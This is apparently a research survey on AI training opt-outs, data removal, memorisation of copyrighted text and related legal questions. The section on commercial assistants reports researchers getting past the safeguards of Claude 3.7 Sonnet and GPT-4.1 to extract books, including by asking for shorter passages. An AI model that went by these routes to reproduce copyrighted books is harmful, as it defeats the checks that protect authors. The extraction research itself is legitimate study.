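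The signal only governs what a company does with a page, so a compliant training crawler can still download it. Google-Extended already worked this way. In principle, such a preference could also cover a copy that a company gets from someone else. But according to Abu-Fadel, Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents online publishers, calls the signal "window dressing". He objects that the four companies haven't promised to avoid Common Crawl or to stop buying text from other scrapers.

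The draft has no official standing. Anyone can submit one, and people submit over 1,000 a year (Cooper, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, 2026). The IETF's AI Preferences working group had already spent nearly two years on the problem and had adopted two other drafts. One defines the uses that an owner can refuse. The other, *AI Preference Attachment* (IETF, 2025), adds a new kind of line to robots.txt, such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`. Cloudflare has its own version, `Content-Signal: ai-train=no`, which it says owners can combine with permission for search.

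Kelley's version has an advantage over both because many crawlers already in use can read it with little change. Google's software discards robots.txt lines that it doesn't recognise, according to Sasson, but the new group contains only familiar kinds of line. This matters because a company that hasn't implemented a format will miss any refusal written in it. Cooper thinks support from four such large companies could make Kelley's format the usual one whatever the working group decides. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers, criticises the companies for backing the draft before the IETF had reviewed it, and objects that the draft treats training as permitted until the owner refuses.

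The companies will start at different times and combine the signal with their older controls in different ways.

| Company | Start | Relation to existing controls |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Began on 30 October 2026; still extending it to all services | A rule that names ClaudeBot takes priority |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Page-level settings take priority; a separate setting covers AI answers |
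| Google | Early 2027 | Counts as blocking Google-Extended, unless the file names Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | GPTBot rules stay in force; no published rule for conflicts |

A day after the announcement, Rijo (2026) wrote in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that no company had said it was reading the signal yet. However, Anthropic's help page says the company "has begun recognizing" it as of 30 October and will extend it to all services over time. Some Anthropic systems therefore seem to follow it already, though the company doesn't specify which. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and promises details later. Meta hasn't committed to the signal.

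These differences can leave pages unprotected without their owner realising. If a site has an old group that allows ClaudeBot everywhere and its owner adds the new refusal, Google will exclude the pages from training, but Anthropic will follow the old group and may train on them. Microsoft's change is riskier for some sites. Its older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, stop counting as AI controls on 1 March 2027. Once Microsoft finds either of its new settings anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on the whole site, so an owner who converts a few pages first could remove the protection from all the others.

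Opting out of training can also remove a site from AI answers. Google-Extended controls both the training of future Gemini models and "grounding", in which Google gives Gemini web pages to draw on while it answers. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse training but allow grounding, so a site that opts out through Google-Extended will also disappear from grounded answers in the Gemini app, though it stays in Google's ordinary search results. Microsoft lets owners decide on training and grounding separately.

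Cooper regrets that the signal has no matching entry for search, since Google and Microsoft, which run almost all of web search, could have made it easy to declare "search: yes; AI training: no". The signal also doesn't cover AI answers built from live web pages. The working group is still debating how to define these uses.

### What counts as training

Kelley's draft takes its definition of AI training from the working group's vocabulary, which isn't final. An older version by Keller and Thomson covered any use of machine learning on data to produce or improve a model for an AI system, which, read literally, includes training a spam filter.

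By March 2026 the group was discussing a narrower category, the production of foundation models, which are general models that developers adapt to many tasks. According to IETF notes, this avoids the need to separate AI training from simple machine learning. But the participants had to decide how much fine-tuning to include. The minutes of the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026) record a suggestion that people at AI companies help define the term. Cooper reports that the group had nearly settled the definition by November but was still discussing some of the wording.

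If the definition left out some fine-tuning, a company could respect a refusal during pretraining but later use the same page to specialise the model. OpenAI describes the signal as covering "foundational generative AI training", which is closer to the narrower category, so an owner who reads "AI training" in the ordinary sense may expect it to cover more.

### Applying a refusal to old crawls

A site that prohibits AI training today may have had no such rule when Common Crawl copied it. A developer who uses the old snapshots can therefore claim that the crawler followed the rules in place at the time.

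Companies generally promise to respect an opt-out only for text they collect afterwards. When a site restricts ClaudeBot, for example, Anthropic takes this as a signal to exclude the site's "future materials" from its training data.

Developers who rely on Common Crawl have another reason to check sites' current robots.txt files. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, follows the rules that name CCBot, so a site that blocked only GPTBot and ClaudeBot can appear even in new snapshots, although its owner has clearly refused AI training.

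Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied refusals retroactively for Apertus. They took the robots.txt files of the top million English domains and the top million domains in other languages, as they stood in January 2025. Where a file refused AI crawlers, they removed the site's pages from all their web data, which dated from 2013 to 2024. If they couldn't reach a file, they treated this as permission. The procedure removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages.

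These percentages probably understate how much text came from owners who object. They leave out smaller sites, which were not on the two lists, and refusals made after January 2025. The rule for unreachable robots.txt files also favours keeping text. Under the IETF standard, a live crawler may fetch everything if a site has no robots.txt, but must stay away if a server error prevents it from reading the file. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used data up to 12 years old, so many unreachable sites had presumably closed, leaving nobody to publish a refusal. Other sites may have been blocking unfamiliar programs, and their owners could be among the most determined to keep AI companies out.

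A site's current opt-out file doesn't always show what the owner of its older pages would have wanted. Domains change owners, so whoever refuses or permits training today may never have owned the site's articles from 2015. A publisher that once blocked every AI crawler may also have reopened its site after a licensing deal with one company. Developers have to choose between applying the file from the time of the crawl and applying the current file retroactively. Both rules are imperfect, but the retroactive one at least takes account of owners who couldn't have known in 2015 that they needed to object.

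### Did Common Crawl remove articles on request?

Fewer developers would need such a procedure if Common Crawl deleted old pages when their owners asked. Several publishers have asked, and so has the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents Danish publishers and artists. In November 2025 the journalist Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles, but that the articles were still in its archives. He found no sign that the files containing the pages had been modified since 2016. Common Crawl's public search tool also showed no captures for some publishers' sites, although their pages were still in the archives. Common Crawl denied that it had lied to publishers.

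Common Crawl's storage format helps explain both the delay and the misunderstanding. It packs thousands of pages from different sites into each large compressed file and publishes a separate index of where each page begins. Removing a site from the index hides it from anyone who looks it up there, but developers of large corpora, including FineWeb's, process whole files and don't need the index. To delete one newspaper's articles, Common Crawl would have to rewrite a huge number of files, and anyone who had already downloaded them would keep the old versions.

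Reisner's evidence is stronger than a general denial because outsiders can check it by opening the archived files. It supports the claim that the articles remained available, but it doesn't show whether Common Crawl meant to mislead anyone. Either way, developers can't treat a publisher's absence from the search tool as evidence that its text is absent from the snapshots.

### Request forms, registries and terms of service

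BigCode, the project behind The Stack, lets programmers check by GitHub username whether the collection contains their code, and then ask for its removal. The team leaves the code out of later versions, and anyone who downloads the collection must agree to move to the latest usable version. This works for code because each repository belongs to a named account, and the person asking can show that the account is theirs. An author whose essay appears on 40 websites has no such account. People also have to know that the collection exists, and removal doesn't affect models already trained on an earlier version.

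A registry could apply an opt-out to every copy of a work, wherever it appears. Spawning, a start-up, built one where artists could list images they didn't want AI companies to use, and Stability AI agreed to leave those images out of a later version of its image generator. For text, a registry could list books by ISBN, but a chapter pasted into a forum usually has no ISBN attached. Owners could instead submit a fingerprint of the text, but light edits could defeat it, as they defeat other kinds of matching. A registry also needs a way to check that whoever lists a work owns it.

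Many sites opt out in their terms of service, which are written in ordinary prose that a crawler can't apply automatically. Longpre and colleagues found that terms restricting crawling cover 45% of C4, about nine times the share that robots.txt had fully closed off. A developer could have a language model read every site's terms, but would then have to decide what they mean. For example, a ban on commercial copying may or may not cover a university's open model, and many such clauses are older than language models. A site's terms also often forbid what its robots.txt allows, so a program that checks only robots.txt would treat the site as willing to be crawled.

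## What does a model lose when copyrighted and opted-out text is left out?

A small model trained without text from sites that opt out of AI training loses almost nothing on general tests, although it may lose some medical knowledge. A model trained only on openly licensed text loses more, mainly on everyday topics. No public experiment has measured either loss in a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

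### Removing opted-out sites

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss the data compliance gap and defines it as the difference in test scores between two otherwise identical models, one trained on a whole corpus and the other on the same corpus without opted-out sites.

The Swiss researchers started from FineWeb-Edu and, like the Apertus team, applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to older pages. They removed sites that blocked any of 11 AI crawlers or crawlers in general, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, science and health.

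Researchers have measured what a model loses without opted-out text in two ways. The exact method is to train one model from scratch on each version of the corpus. The other method takes less compute and starts from a model trained without the opted-out sites. The researchers trained copies of this model further, some with the missing text added back, while gradually shrinking the parameter updates. This only approximates the loss, because the model sees the opted-out text only at the end of training.

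To test the exact method, two models of 1.5 billion parameters were trained on 100 billion tokens each, one with the opted-out sites and one without them. The average score on ten benchmarks was 42.5% with the sites and 42.8% without them. The second model's lead comes entirely from Winogrande, a test of which of two things a sentence refers to. On the other nine benchmarks, it averaged 41.1%, against 41.4% for the model trained with the sites. Differences this small may be chance, and some of the tests could hardly have detected a loss. On a set of common-sense questions with five options, for example, both models did about as well as guessing.

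The team then simulated the whole news industry opting out. They removed text from 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the compliant corpus's tokens, and trained a third model. It averaged 42.6% and did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that had changed over time.

On more specialised tests, the compliant model was worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting statements altered to mislead it. Fan and colleagues used the method that needs less computing power to look for losses in particular fields, adding back text from the largest opted-out sites in one field at a time. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training in total, adding medical text raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding text from news sites, or from mathematics and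 science sites, had no clear effect on the tests for those fields.

The medical result is uncertain. In models trained on only 100 billion tokens, the same text slightly lowered the PubMedQA score. The medical sites supplied about ten billion tokens and the news sites about one billion, so medicine may have stood out because there was more medical text. The models were too small to test mathematical reasoning reliably, so a loss there could have gone unnoticed.

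### Republished copies

Fan and colleagues also searched both versions of the corpus for documents that shared a 50-gram with pages from three opted-out sites.

| Site | Matching documents, full corpus | Matching documents, opted-out sites removed |
|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Removing the New York Times site and every other opted-out site reduced the share of documents that matched the newspaper by only a quarter. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites, with their own robots.txt files, had republished.

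Some matches are not surviving copies of protected works. Medical Xpress republishes press releases and agency reports, so other sites may have taken the same text from the original source. Many of the Stack Exchange matches are quotations, including lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". But a 50-gram search also misses paraphrases and translations. The table therefore shows that removal was incomplete, though it doesn't measure how much protected text was left.

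Republication helps explain why the models lost so little and why so much text survived. A model can learn about an event from an agency report or a blog, so it may lose few facts when a developer removes the newspaper's own page. Smaller publishers also fill gaps, because they opt out less often than large sites. According to *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), the audit by Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 largest domains in three training corpora, but on only 3.4% of a random sample. The near-zero gap thus measures the effect of following robots.txt in January 2025. A filter that also removed republished copies could widen the gap.

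### Training only on openly licensed text

Kandpal and colleagues tested what a developer loses by using only openly licensed text. They filtered the Common Pile, gave more weight to its better sources, and trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from either this mixture or another corpus. In the table, MMLU consists of exam questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, and PIQA covers everyday physical tasks. The average also includes other tests.

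| Training text | Average | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 43.7% | 29.1% | 48.2% | 73.4% |
| OSCAR, lightly filtered web text | 40.9% | 27.6% | 40.8% | 69.7% |
| Common Pile mixture | 40.8% | 29.5% | 39.9% | 65.8% |
| The Pile | 39.6% | 27.8% | 35.8% | 66.8% |
| Common Corpus | 37.6% | 27.0% | 33.6% | 61.0% |
| KL3M | 36.2% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 58.2% |

The Common Pile mixture did about as well as lightly filtered web text but trailed FineWeb by almost three points. It matched or slightly beat FineWeb on academic questions, probably because it contains so many research papers, but did worse on tests of everyday knowledge such as HellaSwag. Kandpal and colleagues point to research suggesting that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports. Such pages are scarce in the Common Pile because the people who write them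 seldom attach an open licence. Common Corpus was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it contains much less English.

The team also trained two larger models, called Comma, with seven billion parameters each. They compared these with models of about the same size that were trained on the same number of tokens, and so with about the same amount of computation. Qwen3, which had far more training, shows what a stronger model could do in 2025.

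| Model | Training tokens | All 11 tests | Nine tests without coding | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4% | 59.9% | 76.2% |
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7% | 58.9% | 62.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8% | 62.1% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 58.8% | 62.2% | 74.1% |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3% | 69.1% | 77.0% |

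Comma beat both Llama models on the overall average, but only because of its coding scores. Without the two coding tests, it was one point behind Llama 1 and 1.5 points behind Llama 2. Programmers often publish their work under open licences, so a model developer who trains only on openly licensed work loses comparatively little code.

The Llama comparison also makes open text look somewhat better than it is. Both Llama models date from 2023, and Comma's developers could use newer methods, such as finishing the training on their best sources. The experiment with identical small models is a fairer test of the text itself, and FineWeb gave better results than the open text in that experiment.

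The biggest obstacle for larger models is the amount of text. After filtering, the Common Pile contains roughly 460 billion tokens, judging by the sizes Kandpal and colleagues report. They repeated many sources six times to train Comma on one trillion tokens, and some sources up to 16 times for two trillion. Training a model on as many tokens as Qwen3 was would take nearly 80 passes through the collection. But more open text is appearing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

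### Newspapers and books

Few researchers can directly test how professional writing affects a model, because they need permission to use it. Norway's government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, so the National Library and two universities obtained consent from rights holders. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting experiments, known as the Mímir project.

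The team trained one seven-billion-parameter model on a base corpus of 40 billion words and another on an extended corpus of 82 billion, which included protected books and newspapers. They also trained the base model further on specific kinds of protected text. The table shows how the total score across nine skills changed.

| Protected text added | Change from base model |
|---|---|
| Books and newspapers, from the start | +6.7% |
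| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books | +3.2% |
| Translated books | −1.1% |
| Fiction books | −1.4% |

The protected text probably doesn't account for all of these gains. About 15 billion of the 42 billion words added to the extended corpus came from other sources, such as web pages and code. The models in the last four rows also had 10,000 more training steps than the base model, and the team didn't give the base model the same extra training on its own corpus. But extra training can't explain all of the gains either, because the fiction and translation models also had it and their scores fell.

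The gain from the newspapers came entirely from Norwegian grammar and usage, where the score rose from 38 to 58, and translation, where it rose from 42 to 53. The world knowledge score hardly changed, from 41.1 to 41.6. The newspapers therefore seem to have improved the model's Norwegian without adding many facts, which fits Fan's result for English news. A developer may need newspapers more in a small language, where other well-edited text is harder to find.

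When de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, which was already trained mainly on English, the benefit of the extended corpus shrank to 0.6%. Mistral may already have learned enough that more text made little difference. Its training data, which its developers haven't disclosed, may also have included similar protected works. Training on about 5,000 Norwegian instructions also narrowed the gap between the two models trained from scratch, from 6.7% to 2.9%.

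Novels may still be useful despite the negative result for fiction, since few of the tests involved storytelling and the fiction model produced the most varied writing. Other evidence on books is limited. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models predicted long documents less well when their further training didn't include Books3. However, one of the test sets consisted of old books, which favours a model trained on other books.

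*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) tested how well leading models could fill in a missing name in passages from books that were in Books3 and books that weren't. Access to Books3 raised the performance of some models by about 21–23%. The legal scholar Matthew Sag objects in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that this is a very narrow definition of performance. His objection is reasonable, because the test measures recall of details from particular books, and a model that does better on it may be no better at reasoning or writing.

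According to an internal document disclosed in court, Meta tested the value of books by replacing part of Llama's training text with pirated books from a collection called LibGen, and benchmark scores then improved notably. Outsiders can't repeat the test without the models and the data. No public experiment has added a large modern book collection to the corpus of a leading model and measured the effect on its general abilities.

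### When computing power outgrows the supply of text

Fan's small models had far more text available than they could use, so other pages could take the place of the ones removed. That may not hold for a developer with enough computing power to go through the web several times. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied this situation with small random samples of Common Crawl. For each sample D, they sought the lowest loss that any model could reach:

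L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(D, M, N)

One experiment trained models on an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it, and compared their loss on three other collections of text. For models with 15 million parameters, four of the five filtered versions gave a lower loss than the unfiltered sample, however long training lasted. For models with 330 million or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five.

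A filter's value depends on whether computing power or text is scarcer. If computing power is scarce, the model can train on only part of the web, and the developer should choose the best part. If text is scarce, the model has to train on the same pages repeatedly and learns less each time. It can then learn more from a poor page it hasn't seen than from another pass over a good one. Large models also seem able to learn from poor text without it interfering with what they learn from the rest. Even documents with their words in random order eventually improved a model with 330 million parameters.

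The computation needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grows quickly with the size of the corpus. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but about ten passes through a sample of ten billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that an unfiltered Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens would outperform one of the filtered versions at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. The estimate is rough, since the full collection is 24,000 times the size of their largest sample. Quality filters still help at ordinary scales. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), they significantly improved models trained on 172 billion tokens.

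Mohri's team tested only filters for language and quality, so their results apply only indirectly to legal removal. If even poor text becomes useful when text is scarce, well-edited news and medical pages should be too. The loss also depends on how much text a filter removes. Removing opted-out text left 92% of FineWeb-Edu, whereas the filter in Mohri's extrapolation keeps only 13% of Common Crawl. A developer who runs short of text could recover far more text by loosening quality filters than by ignoring opt-outs. A developer who uses only openly licensed text runs short much sooner, as the repetition in Comma's training shows.

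Opt-outs could also do harm in a way that quality filters usually don't, by changing the balance between true and false statements. In a simple model by Mohri and colleagues, a language model gives the right answer with probability p, the share of relevant documents that support it. If a filter keeps a fraction a of those documents and a fraction b of the ones that support a wrong answer, the new probability is

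p′ = ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

Filtering therefore lowers accuracy whenever it keeps a larger share of the wrong documents than of the right ones. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites a 2026 study of news sites with a robots.txt file, in which 60.0% of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Suppose that 90% of the articles on a question are right and come from reputable sites, while the rest are wrong and come from misinformation sites. If a developer removes every site that blocks an AI crawler, the formula gives a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. This is a pessimistic case, because most questions have other sources and reputable articles get republished. Still, such an effect would help explain why Fan's compliant model was worse at rejecting false statements.

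Measuring the gap at the scale of a leading commercial model would require training two such models, one with the opted-out text and one without. Apertus comes closest among open projects. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained its larger version on 15 trillion tokens after removing opted-out sites, but they didn't publish a matching model trained with those sites.

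## Does removing a text stop a model from reproducing it?

Removing a text usually stops a model from reproducing it if few other pages contain the same passages. If copies or near-copies remain, the model can often still complete the text word for word. In the most direct test, researchers deleted every exact copy of the passages a model had memorised and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of those passages.

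### Why models memorise some passages

Researchers usually test for memorisation by giving a model the opening of a training passage and checking whether it continues the passage exactly. The probability that it does is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in the continuation, so a small increase at each token can make exact reproduction much more likely. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 90%, it will produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per token, it will do so about 61% of the time.

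A model is more likely to reproduce a text that is repeated in its training data, because training raises the probability of the same tokens with each copy. A longer prompt also makes reproduction more likely, since it leaves less doubt about which text the model is continuing.

Larger models memorise more. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained four models on the same 33.6 billion tokens and tested them on the first 50 tokens of every document. The smallest model (about 350 million parameters) completed 76,648 of these openings exactly, and the largest (2.8 billion) completed 175,813. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that the amount of information a model can memorise grows in proportion to its number of parameters, even when the training data contain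 no patterns to learn. Larger models also memorised sequences faster.

### Books in open models

The most detailed measurements for books come from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, half of them chosen at random. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. For each passage, they calculated the probability that a model given the first 50 tokens would produce exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

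The table shows how much of two books lies within passages that a model would complete with at least the stated probability. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% | Same book, 50% | *Sandman Slim*, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

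Llama 3.1 70B had also memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. But it had memorised very little of most of the 200 books. Across Books3, it could complete only about 0.6% of passages, though an average that low can hide a few books that the model has memorised almost completely.

Tests with short prompts can also underestimate how much of a book a model can reproduce. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The gains shrank as prompts got longer, and some passages could not be extracted at any length tested.

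Cooper and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books. From Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, they could extract only four short stretches, which contained famous quotations such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The model had probably learned these from other web pages. Leaving the book out therefore protected Coates's own prose, but not the quotations that also appeared elsewhere on the web.

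### Books in commercial assistants

Commercial assistants are harder to test because post-training teaches them to refuse and their developers often filter the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each assistant a short opening from a book and repeatedly asked for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers first had to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

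They compared the output with the book and counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched almost exactly and in the right order, because shorter matches might be coincidence. The table shows the results for the first Harry Potter book.

| Assistant | Share of book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
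| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude also produced nearly all of *1984* and of two books that are out of copyright. Most other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, and no assistant reproduced any of *The Duchess War*, a romance among the 13 books. As a check, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and could not extract it either.

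The table can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised, because the researchers used different settings for each one. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which shows that a safeguard worked but not how much of the rest it had memorised. The 4% it reproduced still came to about 3,200 words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning can restore verbatim recall of books in models that refuse direct requests.

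All four models are old, and their developers haven't said whether or how they filtered these books. The results show that copies of some very popular books remained, whatever the developers removed.

### Deduplication and its blind spot

Because repetition drives memorisation, developers can reduce memorisation by keeping only one copy of each text, even if they don't know which texts are sensitive. *FOLD* (2026) calls fuzzy deduplication, which looks for near-duplicates, the dominant technique for cleaning text corpora. *FLUX* (2026) reports that removing near-duplicates from two Common Crawl snapshots from late 2025 cut about 34% of the text, even though both had already been filtered.

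*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), an early test of deduplication, compares three models of 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on ordinary C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without any repeated run of 50 tokens. Both kinds of deduplication reduced memorisation overall. But neither made a difference for passages that had originally occurred more than about 100 times, which models were most likely to memorise. This was probably because some near-duplicates had escaped removal.

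Near-duplicates matter because a model can combine what it learns from them. For *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers inserted ten copies of a test passage into a model's training text and measured how well they could detect that the model had seen it. With exact copies, the detection score was 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. When they replaced four tokens in each copy, the score fell only to 0.87. Such small changes were enough to get the copies past even an aggressive filter for repeated runs of 50 tokens. Detecting a passage is easier than getting a model to output it, so the effect on reproduction may differ.

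A common deduplication rule removes only documents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more, which leaves many looser copies in place. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) examines 200 groups of similar news passages. In 58 of them, the closest match to the chosen passage had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.8, so the rule would keep it and it would add to the memorisation of the original. A developer could lower the threshold, but would then delete separate articles that merely quote the same statement.

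### Deleting every match and training again

Liu and colleagues tested removal much more strictly. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and learned from a sample of FineWeb-Edu. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train the model and give it the first 25 tokens of every document.
2. Collect the cases in which it produces the next 25 tokens exactly. There were 151,598.
3. Delete every stretch of the corpus that shares an n-gram with any of these 50-token passages.
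4. Train a new model from scratch on what remains and repeat the test.

With n = 50, the filter deletes only exact copies of a whole passage. Smaller values also catch partial copies.

| Filter | Share of corpus kept | Passages still completed |
|---|---|---|
| n = 50 | 99.95% | about 40% |
| n = 5 | 69% | about 1% |

Researchers judge unlearning methods by comparing the resulting model with one retrained without the text. The retrained model might still be able to complete many of the removed passages, so even a perfect unlearning method might leave a model that can complete them.

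The passages behind the 40% figure were the openings of web pages, and many came from templates. One family-history site, for example, has hundreds of pages with the same question about where a family came from, each with a different surname. Deleting the McSweeney page leaves all the others, from which a model can learn the wording. Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for a random selection of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of every one. After the strictest filter, most of what remained was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no sign that a model had recreated original prose without similar text in the corpus. A little-known novel has far fewer near-copies than a template does, so removing it should work much better, as the Phi 4 result suggests.

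### Why no choice of n works

Developers usually say a passage is in a corpus if at least one of its n-grams is, and the experiment also shows a problem with this definition. A large n misses edited copies, while a small n matches harmless text that shares a common phrase with the passage. This is why the filter with n = 5 deleted 31% of the corpus. That filter searched for phrases from more than 150,000 passages, so a filter for a single book would delete far less, but it would still delete some harmless text.

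Liu and colleagues showed that someone could exploit the gap deliberately. They chose texts too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article, and made up to 2,000 altered versions of each. In some versions, they replaced tokens at varying positions so that no n-gram of the chosen length survived. After brief fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete one of the texts word for word, although about half the tokens in each version were random. Randomly changing the case of letters often worked too, because it changes the tokens. Cutting the text into 25-token pieces mostly failed.

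An n-gram search would not have found the text in the training data, even though the altered versions could only have been made from it. The definition fails because it is based only on matching strings, not on where they came from. Ordinary web text is rarely altered this way, but excerpts and bad transcriptions have some of the same effect.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

A developer who wants to keep a text but prevent its reproduction can change how the model learns from it. The Goldfish loss, which other researchers proposed in 2024, skips a fixed share of tokens when it calculates the loss. Suppose the share is one word in four:

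The old lighthouse **[keeper]** climbed the stairs **[every]** night.

The model still receives the whole sentence as input, so "keeper" helps it predict "climbed". But training never rewards it for predicting "keeper" after "The old lighthouse". If the model later continues from those three words, it must predict the next one from general patterns of English. It may produce "stood" instead, and is then likely to diverge from the original.

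The Goldfish loss has to skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage. If it skipped different ones each time, the model would eventually learn them all. It therefore uses a hash, a function that always turns the same input into the same number, to decide from the preceding tokens whether to skip the next one. The token masking used against medical knowledge also leaves tokens out of the loss, but it chooses them by subject, while the Goldfish loss chooses them arbitrarily.

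For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues skipped 2% of tokens, deciding whether to skip each one from the 50 tokens before it. At that rate, a run of 500 tokens almost certainly contains a skipped token, but a run of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none, and a run of ten has an 82% chance. The method should therefore protect a chapter much better than a phone number.

### The Apertus tests

To test the method, the team added passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books, to the training text between one and 128 times. They then prompted the resulting base models with 50 to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. They measured the overlap with Rouge-L, which is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the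 original.

When it always chose the most probable token, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.178 on passages it had never seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times. This output often got stuck in loops, which could have hidden memorised text, but the scores were also close when token choice was partly random, at 0.175 and 0.180. The eight-billion-parameter model also scored about the same on seen and unseen passages.

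The team compared the Goldfish loss with the ordinary loss in smaller experiments, but didn't train a second Apertus with the ordinary loss. Models of one, three and eight billion parameters memorised far less with the Goldfish loss, although recall still rose slightly in the largest one for the most repeated passages. The Goldfish loss reduced the models' ability only slightly or not at all. On HellaSwag, for example, the largest model scored 66.6% with it and 65.7% without it.

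Near-duplicates are again the main weakness. If two websites break a poem's lines in different places, the preceding tokens differ, and so does the hash. The program then skips different words in each version, and the model can learn the words skipped in one version from the other. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or more, all from works that appear all over the web, including the Bible, the US Constitution, Shakespeare's plays and Keats's poems. Liu's altered texts, which also had different gaps in each version, show that a model can fill in the gaps by combining copies.

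The Gutenberg test is weak evidence about modern bestsellers because the team inserted identical copies of each passage, whereas fans quote a popular novel in many slightly different forms.

### Which method to use

Removal is the right choice when the developer shouldn't train on a text at all, for example because its owner has opted out. It works best for text that appears in few places and worst for text that other sites republish, such as news articles. The model also loses whatever it would have learned from the text.

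Deduplication makes sense for almost any corpus, since it saves computation and reduces memorisation, including of texts that nobody has identified as a risk. It leaves one copy of each text, so it can't satisfy an opt-out.

The Goldfish loss suits long texts that a developer may use but doesn't want the model to recite. It works better after thorough deduplication, because fewer variants of a text remain from which the model could learn the tokens the loss skips. For short items such as email addresses, masking is more dependable. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) instead proposes keeping every token in the loss but giving common, uninformative ones less weight.

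None of these methods is enough alone for the most widely quoted books. A developer would also have to filter the model's output by checking it against the books, but Ahmed's team got past such filters, partly by requesting shorter passages at a time.

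## Does removal reduce legal exposure over copyright?

Removing protected text before training lowers the risk of a claim over training or output, but it can't undo an unlawful download. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covered pirated books that the company had downloaded and kept, whether or not it trained a model on them. Removal has a more direct legal effect in the EU, where the main copyright exception for commercial developers doesn't cover text whose owner has validly opted out.

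### Four acts that can infringe

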